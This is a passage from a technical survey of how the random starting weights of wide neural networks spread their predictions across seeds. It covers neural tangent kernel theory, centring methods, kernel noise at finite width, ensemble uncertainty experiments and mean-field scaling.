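Biases break the rule in a similar way. If a network with one hidden layer also has a random output bias, and all its starting values are multiplied by 1.5, the part of K that comes from the weights is multiplied by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. The part from the output bias is multiplied by only 1.5², or 2.25, so the total doesn't scale as a single power of c. Many networks start their biases at zero, which leaves K with its exact factor of c^(2L). But training those biases adds terms to Θ, some of which grow more slowly with c than the rest, so Q still depends on the scale.

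The ratio of bias scale to weight scale also affects predictions. In Jin and Montúfar's result for normally distributed starting values, the penalty on bending at input x is proportional to (σ_b² + σ_w²x²)², where σ_b and σ_w are the standard deviations of the hidden layer's biases and input weights. When the two are equal, the penalty is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0. When the bias variance is a tenth of the weight variance, it is 1,681 times as large, so the correction bends almost entirely near zero. Two starts with the same weight variance can therefore lead to different average predictions as well as different spreads.

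### Removing the starting function

As in linear regression, the seed spread adds to a single model's error. If the true value at x is g(x), the expected squared error is (Qy − g(x))² plus the spread at x. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved this decomposition for the error over all inputs.

Starting with an output of zero everywhere would avoid the extra error, but the weights themselves cannot all be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed an antisymmetrical initialisation, which joins two copies of a network with identical starting weights:

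h(x) = (1/√2) f(x; θ) − (1/√2) f(x; θ′), with θ′ = θ at the start.

The two copies' outputs cancel exactly before training. Their gradients have opposite signs, so their weights move apart once training begins. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so Θ is unchanged, and the trained prediction is Qy for every seed. Using two copies doubles the number of weights.

An older "doubling trick", which the same paper credits to Chizat and Bach (2018), duplicates only the neurons of the last hidden layer and gives each duplicate the opposite output weight. This also sets the starting output to zero, but it changes the kernel Θ. The gradients that reach earlier layers through a neuron and its duplicate cancel, so those layers contribute nothing to Θ at the start, while the contributions of the last two layers of weights double.

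In a test on Boston house prices, with 400 training examples and a hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, the antisymmetrical start gave a much lower test error than the ordinary one. But the starting weights were five times Glorot's scale, which by the c^(2L) rule makes the spread about 625 times as large. The gain at an ordinary scale would therefore be much smaller. The paper also reports a test on a classifier of handwritten digits with four hidden layers of 400 neurons, trained with Adam and cross-entropy loss, which the theory does not cover. Training was again faster, and accuracy on both training and test images passed 90% after one pass through the data.

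Another way to centre a network is to subtract its own untrained output. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, train the difference f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀), with θ₀ frozen. The subtraction has to be in place before training, because subtracting f₀ from a network that has already fitted its labels would leave an output of y − f₀(X) on the training inputs instead of y. At finite width, centred networks still differ a little between seeds because their kernels differ.

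Setting only the output weights to zero is a simpler way to centre a network, but it changes what the network learns. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, point out that the hidden layers then receive no gradient at the start of training, because the gradient would have to pass through the zero weights. In a very wide network, only the output layer effectively trains, and K replaces Θ in Q. In the ReLU example with a label of 1, the prediction at the test input would be 0.68 instead of 0.55.

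### When the spread is a Bayesian posterior

In linear regression from an isotropic start, each trained model is an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior. For wide networks this is usually false. If the prior is a Gaussian process with covariance K and the labels have no noise, the posterior variance at x is

K(x,x) − K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹K(X,x).

The trained network's variance equals the Bayesian posterior variance only if Q = K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹. In the one-point example, Bayesian inference gives Q = 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, the smallest possible for any Q. Gradient descent gives Q = 0.4 and a variance of 0.76.

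The two agree when Θ is proportional to K. This happens when only the output layer is trained, because that layer's contribution to Θ is K up to a constant. Lee and colleagues name one other case, a network without biases whose activation function is the identity.

Wide networks with one hidden layer meet the first condition without being designed to when they use standard scaling and a single learning rate. Jin and Montúfar proved that training all the weights of the linearised network then gives the same predictions as training only the output weights, up to a difference of order 1/N. In the infinite-width limit, the predictions from different random seeds are therefore samples from a posterior. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that the weights between hidden layers still train in deeper networks, so the two kinds of training no longer give the same predictions.

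He and colleagues, whose work on Bayesian ensembles came up under linear regression, trace the mismatch to missing variance. In a linear model, every trainable weight also contributes to the starting function. In a wide network, the earlier layers contribute to Θ, but the variance of f₀ is only K, the output layer's contribution to Θ. To add the missing variance, they draw a second set of random weights for each network, set those for the output layer to zero, and take the inner product of this set with the gradient of f at the start. The result is a random function with covariance Θ − K. Adding it to the network's output and keeping it fixed during training raises the starting covariance from K to Θ. Each trained network is then a sample from the posterior with prior covariance Θ.

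This repair increases the spread, while centring removes it. The table compares the options for the ReLU example with training input (1, 0) and test input (0.6, 0.8).

| Network | Variance before training | Q | Variance after training | Posterior sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only output weights train | 0.5 | 0.678 | 0.270 | yes, for prior K |
| All weights train | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.279 | no |
| All train, with the random function of He and colleagues | 1 | 0.550 | 0.697 | yes, for prior Θ |
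| All train, centred | 0 | 0.550 | 0 | no, gives the posterior mean for prior Θ |

He and colleagues proved that the first three variances always come in this order when the labels have no noise, so an ordinary ensemble is more confident than the posterior for prior Θ. Whether it is too confident depends on the task, because neither prior is guaranteed to be right.

Their experiments give mixed evidence that the wider spread helps. They trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits mixed with images from NotMNIST, another dataset, counting every answer on the foreign images as wrong. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, the modified ensembles had an error more than 15% lower than ordinary ones. On digits alone, their error was about 0.2% higher. The same comparison showed no clear difference when the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of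 small photographs, and the foreign images came from SVHN, a set of house numbers.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues aim for the posterior mean instead of samples, and allow for noisy labels. To the squared-error loss (with its factor of ½) they add (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², the same kind of penalty that noisy labels required in linear regression. The trained function becomes

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X)(Θ(X,X) + βI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

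This is the posterior mean for a Gaussian process with label noise of variance β, but with f₀ as the prior mean, so it still depends on the seed. Earlier papers used the same penalty but assumed that the network stays close to its linear model, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that it does.

On its own, the penalty increases the seed spread because the network keeps more of its starting function. In the ReLU example, β = 1 raises the spread from 0.279 to 0.351 at the test input and from 0 to 0.125 at the training input. Ordinary weight decay has the opposite effect. The paper cites Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020) for the result that, in the infinite-width limit, weight decay eventually drives the output to zero everywhere, including on the training data.

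The paper removes the dependence on the seed by training a shifted network, f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) + m(x), where the user chooses the prior mean m. With m = 0 this is the centred network of Kobayashi and colleagues. In the infinite-width limit, a single run gives the posterior mean for prior Θ, whatever the seed. On Kin8nm, a regression benchmark, one such run had a test error of 0.099, against 0.104 for an ensemble of five wide networks and 0.788 for a single wide network without the penalty. This comparison does not separate the benefit of the shift from that of the penalty. A single centred run also gives no measure of uncertainty, because its spread over seeds is zero no matter how little data there is.

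### How far the limit applies to real networks

Practical networks learn features, so their kernel Θ changes during training and the formula for Q fails. This is a good reason to doubt the exact numbers. The c^(2L) rule, for example, depends on Q staying the same as σ changes. The argument for K is unaffected because it does not involve training. Any wide network under standard or NTK scaling starts from a random function of order 1. If training outside the kernel regime removes the spread, it must remove that function more thoroughly than training with a fixed kernel would.

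Some fairly realistic networks stay close to the limit. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network (an image classifier with connections that skip layers) with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared-error loss and SGD with momentum. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear model. However, they used small learning rates. In their other experiments, the gap between the network and its linear model grew with dataset size and shrank with width. With cross-entropy loss, the gap could become much larger late in training.

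Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the starting function still matters further from the limit. They trained ensembles of eight Wide ResNet 28-10 networks, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. They used disagreement within each ensemble to detect images from other datasets. Centred ensembles were about as accurate as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and better at detecting most of the other datasets, even though all the networks had reached a training loss of almost zero. The starting function therefore seems to affect predictions even after the network has fitted its data. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the paper marks improvements as notable at the loose threshold of p < 0.2. Detection scores also depend on how the spread varies from image to image, so they do not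 measure how much of the spread centring removed.

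## Finite width and the randomness of the kernel

In an infinitely wide network, seed spread comes entirely from the starting function f₀, so centred networks all make the same predictions. A real network has finitely many neurons, so its tangent kernel Θ also depends on the random starting weights. Two centred networks therefore start with zero output everywhere but learn slightly different functions from the same data. This kernel noise adds to the spread from f₀.

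### Where kernel noise comes from

With one hidden layer, each entry of Θ is an average over N independent neurons, so its variance is the variance of one neuron's contribution divided by N. In the ReLU example with σ = 1 and training input x₁ = (1, 0), Θ(x₁, x₁) has mean 1 and variance 3/N. Its standard deviation is 0.17 at a width of 100 and 0.017 at a width of 10,000.

A centred network that stays in the kernel regime predicts Qy, where y is the training label and Q = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁). At the test input (0.6, 0.8), Q averages about 0.55 and has a variance of about 0.45/N, where N is the width. The variance would be 2.2/N if the two kernel entries varied independently, but seeds with a large Θ(x₁, x₁) tend to have a large Θ(x, x₁), and this shared variation cancels in the ratio. With a label of 1 and a width of 100, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.067.

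The spread caused by kernel noise depends on the labels, unlike the spread at infinite width. The variance of Qy is proportional to y², so changing the label from 1 to 10 makes the variance a hundred times as large. Subtracting the mean from the labels before training can therefore reduce the spread of a centred ensemble.

Deeper networks behave similarly when their depth is fixed. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) argued that the kernel varies in proportion to p^(−1/4), where p is the number of parameters, and that the trained output varies by a similar amount. Since p grows as the square of the width N, this is again proportional to 1/√N. In *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, Huang and Yau (2019) proved that, for smooth activation functions, the starting kernel is within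 about 1/√N of its infinite-width value, apart from logarithmic factors.

If depth grows along with width, the kernel stays random however wide the network becomes. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, studied ReLU networks whose weights have variance σ_w²/fan-in. Let λ be the depth divided by the width. For σ_w² above 2, the value in He's rule, they proved that

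E[Θ(x,x)²]/E[Θ(x,x)]² → (e^(5λ)/(2λ)) · (1 − (1 − e^(−4λ))/(4λ)).

Subtracting 1 gives the kernel's variance relative to its squared mean. This is 0.04 for λ = 0.01, 0.45 for λ = 0.1 and 55 for a network as deep as it is wide. The relative variance also grows exponentially with λ at σ_w² = 2, though more slowly. Some of this variation cancels in Q, so predictions may vary less than the kernel does.

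For σ_w² below 2, Seleznova and Kutyniok found that the kernel's relative variance goes to zero. The trainable biases cause this. In their formulas, the weights' contribution to Θ has the same relative variance at every σ_w, but with small weights this contribution shrinks exponentially with depth. The rest of Θ comes mainly from the biases of the last few layers and is similar for every seed and every input. Without biases, smaller weights would not make the kernel less random.

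### Splitting the variance into its sources

Kobayashi and colleagues combined function noise and kernel noise in one approximate formula. They considered linearised networks, which follow the linear model around their starting weights exactly. Let Q_θ be computed from one seed's kernel and Q̄ from the average kernel over seeds. The trained output is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q̄(y − f₀(X)) + (Q_θ − Q̄)(y − f₀(X)).

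If every seed had the average kernel, the last term would vanish. The variance of f(x) has five parts:

- **Function noise, Vᵃ**, is the variance of f₀(x) − Q̄f₀(X). It is the finite-width version of the infinite-width formula and does not shrink with width.
- **Pure kernel noise, Vᶜ**, is approximately the variance of Q_θy, which is the whole spread of a centred ensemble.
- **The interaction, Vⁱ**, is the variance of (Q_θ − Q̄)f₀(X). Training has to remove the starting outputs on the training inputs as well as fit the labels, and a random kernel makes this removal random too.
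- **The correlation term, Vᶜᵒʳ**, collects the covariances between the other pieces.
- **The remainder** is of order 1/N².

Pure kernel noise (Vᶜ), the interaction (Vⁱ) and the correlation term are all of order 1/N. With one training example, Vⁱ equals Vᶜ multiplied by K(x₁, x₁)/y², so the interaction matters most when the starting outputs are large compared with the labels.

The table shows the size of each term in the ReLU example with label 1, and how that size depends on the output scale α, which multiplies the network's output.

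| Term | Size at (0.6, 0.8) | Dependence on α |
|---|---|---|
| Function noise, Vᵃ | 0.279 | α² |
| Pure kernel noise, Vᶜ | 0.45/N | none |
| Interaction, Vⁱ | 0.23/N | α² |
| Correlation, if f₀ and Θ come from separate draws | −0.005/N | α² |
| Correlation, if f₀ and Θ share their weights | −0.69/N | α² |

The two correlation rows differ because Kobayashi and colleagues' formula assumes that the noise in the kernel is unrelated to the starting function, whereas in an ordinary network both come from the same weights. The starting function is then a weighted sum of the same gradients that make up the kernel, and training with the network's own kernel removes more of that function than training with an average kernel would. In this example, the correlation term of −0.69/N nearly cancels the other two terms of order 1/N, which total 0.68/N, so an ordinary network of width 100 has nearly the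 same seed spread as an infinitely wide one. This close match is a coincidence that depends on the label. With a label of 2, Vᶜ would be 1.8/N and the spread would clearly exceed the infinite-width value.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes squared-error loss and training to convergence. The variance of a linearised network is infinite at any finite width, because very rare seeds give a nearly singular kernel matrix and therefore enormous predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues deal with this by approximating Q_θ near the average kernel. Their result describes the variance measured over a fixed number of seeds, which are unlikely to include one of these rare seeds if the network is wide. They proved it for one hidden layer and gave an informal argument for deeper networks.

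Applying the formula to networks that train in the usual way also requires assuming that the kernel changes by only about 1/N during training. Lee and colleagues had proved a weaker bound of 1/√N, and Kobayashi and colleagues treated the 1/N rate as a conjecture supported by experiments. But Huang and Yau had already proved much of this conjecture by showing that at training time t the kernel changes at a rate of at most about (1 + t)/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, so it excludes ReLU, and it covers only a limited training time, which grows with width.

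Kobayashi and colleagues also measured the change in networks trained on 500 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With two layers of weights, the relative change fell from 0.221 at a width of 512 to 0.037 at a width of 4,096, a factor of 6.0. With three layers, it fell from 0.350 to 0.070, a factor of 5.0. The conjectured rate of 1/N would give a factor of 8 and a rate of 1/√N would give 2.8, so the measurements are closer to the conjecture but do not match it exactly.

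If the conjecture holds, each prediction of the fully trained network is within about 1/N of the linearised network's prediction. For an ordinary network, this difference could change the variance by an amount of order 1/N, which is as large as the kernel-noise terms, so the theory doesn't guarantee the terms' exact values after full training. But a centred network's predictions vary by only about 1/√N between seeds, so the same error changes the variance by at most about N^(−3/2), which is small compared with Vᶜ in a wide network.

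### Reducing the output scale

Suppose we multiply the output of an NTK-scaled network by α and divide the learning rate by α² to keep the speed of training the same. The starting function is multiplied by α. The kernel is multiplied by α², but this factor cancels in Q. Function noise, the interaction and the correlation term each contain the starting function twice, so they are multiplied by α². Pure kernel noise contains only Q and the labels, so it doesn't change:

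Var[f(x)] ≈ α²(Vᵃ + Vⁱ + Vᶜᵒʳ) + Vᶜ.

Reducing α thus cannot lower the spread below Vᶜ, which is of order 1/N. In the ReLU example at a width of 10,000, Vᶜ is 0.000045, and the spread is 0.279 for α = 1, 0.0028 for α = 0.1 and 0.00007 for α = 0.01. Function noise and kernel noise are equal when α is about 1.3/√N, or 0.013 at this width.

In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the starting weights by c has the same effect, with c^L in place of α. So at finite width, the c^(2L) rule for infinitely wide networks fails once c^L is close to 1/√N. With three layers of weights and a width of 10,000, this happens at c ≈ 0.22.

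An output scale α of 1/√N turns NTK scaling into mean-field scaling, because it changes the last layer's multiplier from 1/√N to 1/N. The linear description fails at about the same point. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) estimates that each output weight moves by about 1/(α√N) during training. At α = 1/√N, this movement is as large as the starting weights, so the hidden layers learn features and the kernel changes. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) likewise found, in experiments on images of clothes, that the boundary between the linear and feature-learning regimes lies at an α proportional to 1/√N.

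The prediction that spread falls as α² is therefore reliable only when α is well above 1/√N. At smaller α, the network may have more or less spread than Vᶜ, because its kernel no longer stays near its starting value. Centring reduces the spread to Vᶜ without leaving the kernel regime, because it removes the starting function and keeps α at 1.

### Experiments on the separate terms

Kobayashi and colleagues first mapped the terms over a plane. They placed training points in a star shape, with labels of 1 and −1, and fitted 300 linearised ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Total variance reached about 0.13, function noise about 0.11 and pure kernel noise about 0.03, while the interaction stayed below 0.0003. Function noise increased with distance from the training points. Pure kernel noise depended mostly on the angle between a test point and the training points, as seen from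 the origin.

They then trained ensembles of 100 linearised networks on two-class problems with 100 images each. They used fully connected networks for MNIST and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, for CIFAR-10. Pure kernel noise and the interaction fell as 1/N, and the remainder fell as 1/N². Both rates also held for networks with three and five layers of weights, which the proof does not cover. However, these networks took their starting function and their kernel from separate random draws, as the formula assumes. The experiment therefore confirms the formula in that case but gives little evidence about the correlation term in ordinary networks.

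On 100 MNIST images, the difference in variance between linearised and fully trained networks, divided by Vᶜ + Vⁱ, did not grow as the width increased to about 3,000. Full training therefore changes the variance by an amount of order 1/N, as expected, but that amount need not be negligible compared with the kernel noise.

The correlation term was large in practice. For convolutional networks of width 256 trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the variances of the linearised ensembles were 1.277 with function noise only, 0.106 with kernel noise only and 0.443 with the interaction only. These add up to 1.83, but the ordinary ensemble's variance was 0.400. Full training gave nearly the same pattern, with 0.442 for the ordinary ensemble and 1.316 for function noise only. On all of MNIST, the corresponding variances were 0.08 and 0.22. The members of an ordinary ensemble can thus disagree much less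 than those of an ensemble with function noise alone, as the negative correlation in the ReLU example suggests. Kobayashi and colleagues left the correlation term out of their comparisons because it is hard to isolate.

### Removing one source of noise from an ensemble

The main experiments tested whether the two sources of noise differ in their ability to reveal unfamiliar inputs. Centring each network leaves only kernel noise. To leave only function noise, Kobayashi and colleagues started every member of an ensemble from the same weights, subtracted the shared starting function, and added the output of a different untrained network to each member:

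f(x) = f(x; θᶜ after training) − f(x; θᶜ at the start) + f(x; θ₀).

The shared weights θᶜ give every member the same starting kernel, and the frozen weights θ₀ give each its own starting function.

The detection score is the probability that the ensemble's variance is higher on a random image from another dataset than on a random test image from the dataset it was trained on. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows Kobayashi and colleagues' results for networks trained on full datasets. LSUN contains photographs of scenes, EMNIST contains handwritten letters, and KMNIST contains Japanese characters.

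| Training set and network | Measure | Ordinary ensemble | Kernel noise only | Function noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | test accuracy | 95.70% | 94.43% | 97.48% |
| | detects FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| | detects EMNIST | 0.930 | 0.873 | 0.943 |
| | detects KMNIST | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | test accuracy | 62.68% | 57.03% | 58.83% |
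| | detects SVHN (house numbers) | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.455 |
| | detects LSUN | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet 28-10, cross-entropy | test accuracy | 89.36% | 89.56% | 89.01% |
| | detects SVHN | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| | detects LSUN | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet 28-10, squared error | test accuracy | 77.94% | 77.88% | 75.34% |
| | detects SVHN | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.841 |
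| | detects LSUN | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.784 |

On MNIST, function noise alone gave the best accuracy and detection, and kernel noise alone gave the worst. The ordinary ensemble was in between, so kernel noise seems to make the ensemble's variance less useful for this task.

The ensembles ranked differently on CIFAR-10. With the plain convolutional network, the ordinary ensemble was the most accurate and was best at detecting inputs from both other datasets. The ensemble with only function noise scored 0.455 on house numbers, which is worse than chance, because its members disagreed less about house numbers than about the kind of photographs they had trained on. With WideResNet 28-10, the ensemble with only kernel noise was usually best, and the one with only function noise was worst on every dataset.

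The WideResNet differences under cross-entropy loss are very small. On LSUN, for example, the centred ensemble's advantage is 0.004, and the standard deviation over repeated runs is 0.002 to 0.003. The differences are larger under squared-error loss, where centring raised the SVHN score from 0.863 to 0.880. Training was short, with 10 passes through the data for cross-entropy and 30 for squared error.

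The linear theory predicted detection well in the smaller experiments. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary ensemble's LSUN score was 0.809 when linearised and 0.789 after full training, and the centred ensemble's scores were 0.693 and 0.691. Replacing full gradient descent with SGD hardly changed the scores on 1,000 MNIST images. But the theory probably does not apply to the WideResNet results. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the kernel of realistic networks keeps changing through most of training. The WideResNet experiment therefore does not show that Vᵃ and Vᶜ have the sizes the formula gives.

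### What the spread says about uncertainty

People often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that the training data provide little information about an input. In the ReLU example with one training input at (1, 0), this interpretation fits function noise well but kernel noise poorly.

| Test input | Angle to the training input | Function noise, Vᵃ | Pure kernel noise, Vᶜ |
|---|---|---|---|
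| (1, 0) | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 53° | 0.279 | 0.45/N |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 0.462 | 0.20/N |
| (−1, 0) | 180° | 0.500 | 0 |

Function noise increases steadily as the test input moves away from the training input, while kernel noise rises and then falls back to zero. At (−1, 0), the neurons that respond to the training input are all inactive, so training does not change the prediction. Every centred network therefore predicts exactly 0 there, and the ensemble has no spread even though its networks have learned nothing about that input.

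The starting scale can therefore change which inputs look unfamiliar. If function noise dominates, increasing σ multiplies all the variances by about the same factor, so the ranking of inputs and the detection scores don't change. Near the floor, reducing σ gives kernel noise more influence and can reverse the ranking. In this example, predictions from a network with a very small output scale would appear more certain at (−1, 0) than at (0.6, 0.8), at least while the linear description holds.

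Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reached a similar conclusion for networks that train only their output weights, starting from zero. These networks have no function noise. Dern and colleagues proved that the average prediction over seeds is exactly the prediction of an infinitely wide network, provided there are more hidden neurons than training examples and the random hidden weights meet fairly mild conditions. The seed spread is then the expected squared difference between a finite network's prediction and the infinite network's. It measures how much the prediction would change with more neurons, which need not reflect how much information the data provide about the input.

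There is a special case in which kernel noise does have a Bayesian meaning. If the hidden neurons' outputs, viewed as random functions of the input, were Gaussian processes, the spread would be

Var[f(x)] = R(x) · yᵀK(X,X)⁻¹y/(N − n − 1),

where R(x) is the posterior variance for a prior with covariance K. The spread would then rank inputs exactly as the posterior variance does. It would also become very large as the width fell towards the number of examples, so kernel noise is small only when N is large compared with n.

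Real hidden neurons do not meet this condition. Dern and colleagues compared ReLU networks of width 200, trained on six points, with the posterior variance and found clearly different patterns. With one training example, the posterior variance rises from 0.270 at (0.6, 0.8) to 0.449 at (0, 1), but the spread of networks that train only their output weights, starting from zero, falls from 1.03/N to 0.80/N.

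This interpretation applies to networks whose initial output is zero. An ordinary NTK-scaled network still has function noise at infinite width. This noise depends on the starting scale as well as the data, so a low spread shows only that a prediction depends little on the random starting weights. The networks can all make the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't measure noise in the labels or show what a different design would have predicted.

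*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) supports this caution for classifiers. It studies very wide classifiers trained with the same kind of penalty that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used for regression, and each network's starting function again acts as its prior mean. The paper treats the resulting spread as a form of uncertainty but distinguishes it from Bayesian uncertainty.

Two methods use infinite-width theory to try to obtain an ensemble's uncertainty from a single network. *TULiP* (2025) estimates how the trained output would respond to random changes in the starting function, and *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) starts from the formula for the variance of an infinitely wide ensemble. This theory includes function noise but no kernel noise. That is a reasonable approximation for a wide network with an ordinary starting function, but it would miss the whole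 spread of a centred ensemble.

Other recent studies measure how much the error varies between seeds rather than the spread of predictions. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks to classify MNIST and CIFAR images and to estimate particle energies from calorimeter data. With enough training examples, the standard deviation of the test loss over seeds became a constant fraction of its mean, at both finite and infinite width, so more data reduced both in the same proportion. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) studies networks that map one function to another, and divides the variance of their test error into a part due to the starting weights and a part due to the choice of training examples. Neither study separates function noise from kernel noise, and the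 experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues still appear to be the most direct test of that distinction.

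## Theory of networks that learn features

When the output scale α falls to about 1/√N, networks begin to learn features and the linear theory of seed spread no longer holds. Theory for this regime is less complete. Its main prediction is that the seed spread of a wide network is of order 1/N even without centring, and that stronger feature learning can reduce it further.

### Why the output scale decides the regime

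A network with two weights shows the effect. Let u be its input weight and v its output weight, both starting at 1. With an input of 1 and no nonlinear function, the centred output is f = α(uv − 1). If the label is 1, training ends when uv = 1 + 1/α. The weights start equal and always have equal gradients, so both end at √(1 + 1/α).

For α = 100, each weight ends at 1.005. The gradient of f with respect to u is αv, so it changes by 0.5%, and a linear model around the starting weights describes training almost exactly. For α = 0.01, each weight ends at 10.05 and the gradient grows tenfold. The linear model would put the weights at 51, because it keeps the gradient fixed.

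Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a large output scale has this effect in any smooth model, however few weights it has. They compared two effects of a single gradient step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the output's gradients. Training is lazy when the loss falls much faster than the gradients change. For squared error, it is enough that

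r = ‖αf₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / (α‖Df₀‖²)

is much smaller than 1. Here αf₀ is the starting output on the training data, and Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of the unscaled output with respect to the weights. In a centred network the starting output is zero, so r falls as 1/α. Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time the weights of such a network move by an amount of order 1/α, and its outputs stay within order 1/α of the linear model's.

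Without centring, ‖αf₀ − y‖ grows with α, and r levels off at a constant because training must undo a starting function proportional to α, which takes the same relative change in the weights at any large α. Increasing α therefore makes an ordinary network lazier only up to a point, after which only more width helps. For one hidden layer of width N with a multiplier s on the output sum, Chizat and colleagues found that r is on average at most about 1/√N + 1/(Ns). Both terms vanish as N grows under NTK scaling (s = 1/√N), but the second stays at 1 under mean-field scaling (s = 1/N), so width alone doesn't force a mean-field network into the kernel regime.

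### From the starting weights to the output scale

In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, changing the initialisation scale from 1 to σ is equivalent to setting the output scale α to σ^L and dividing the learning rate by σ², even outside the kernel regime. Each weight can be written as w = σw′, where w′ starts with the variance that the weights have at σ = 1. The output is then σ^L f(x; w′), and gradient descent on w with learning rate η changes w′ exactly as gradient descent on w′ with learning rate η/σ² would.

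Because of the exponent, a modest reduction in σ can move a deep network out of the kernel regime. Under NTK scaling at a width of 10,000, the boundary α = 1/√N is at σ = 0.22 for a network with three layers of weights and at σ = 0.63 for one with ten.

Chizat and colleagues tested the effect of the starting scale σ on networks with 50 hidden ReLU neurons. The training set had 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with labels from a network of three neurons. Test error rose with σ and then levelled off at the error of the linear model. In a second test, they multiplied the centred output of VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, by a factor α between 1 and 10⁷. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as α grew and then levelled off.

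A widened VGG-11 reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. But the lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, so much of the gap may come from slow training, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to very unequal learning speeds in different directions. The formulas for the spread across seeds after convergence would not describe such a network, because it still has large errors on its training data.

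### Why wide networks with mean-field scaling agree

Take the mean-field network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢ·x),

trained with a learning rate proportional to N. The path of each neuron's weights depends on their starting values and on the training errors. Other neurons influence this path only through the errors, which depend on an average over all neurons. In an infinitely wide network that average is the same for every seed, so the errors are too. A particular neuron still has different weights under different seeds, but the distribution of weights over all the neurons follows a single path, and the output depends only on this distribution. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) is one of the original papers on this limit.

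Yang and Hu calculated how much the hidden layer changes in one training step. Under NTK scaling, each neuron's output changes by order 1/√N, which shrinks to zero as the network widens. Under mean-field scaling, the change is of order 1, so the network still learns features at infinite width.

A network that learns features in this limit must start with an output close to zero. If the untrained output, a sum of N terms with random signs, were of order 1, the effective output weights, including the multiplier, would have to be of order 1/√N. Training moves each hidden neuron's output in a direction that depends on the sign of its output weight, so the resulting changes in f add up instead of cancelling. If each neuron's output changed by order 1, f would change by order N × 1/√N = √N, and training would diverge. Effective output weights of order 1/N avoid this, but they reduce the untrained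 output to order 1/√N.

Yang and Hu proved the corresponding result for deep networks with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU. If a scaling allows stable training and feature learning, then in the infinite-width limit the network's output starts at exactly zero and its trained function is deterministic. Their proof covers any fixed number of training steps, but not a number that grows with width. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same limit to study deep networks under μP.

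At infinite width, NTK scaling removes only kernel noise, while mean-field scaling also removes function noise. Under mean-field scaling, networks trained from different seeds therefore make the same predictions on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Yang and Hu point out that such a limit has no Bayesian interpretation.

### How fast the spread shrinks

The output of a finite-width mean-field network is an average over N neurons that follow nearly independent paths. It should therefore deviate from the infinite-width limit by order 1/√N, which makes the spread across seeds of order 1/N. At a width of 10,000, this spread is of order 0.0001, compared with order 1 for an NTK-scaled network.

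Two recent papers study these deviations in networks with one hidden layer trained by SGD. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) proves a central limit theorem, which shows that deviations from the mean-field path, multiplied by √N, approach a normal distribution, and gives an explicit formula for the variance of the prediction at any input. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds a covariance formula to a known central limit theorem, so the variance can be calculated numerically without training many networks. The calculation requires the mean-field path, which the paper approximates with one very wide network, and the solution of a second equation that runs backwards in time. Because SGD draws examples at random, this variance may not come only from the starting weights. Xodarev (2025), in *Feature Learning in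 Wide Neural Networks under μP*, states a squared error of order 1/N that holds uniformly over training time, but only for noisy, regularised training under extra assumptions.

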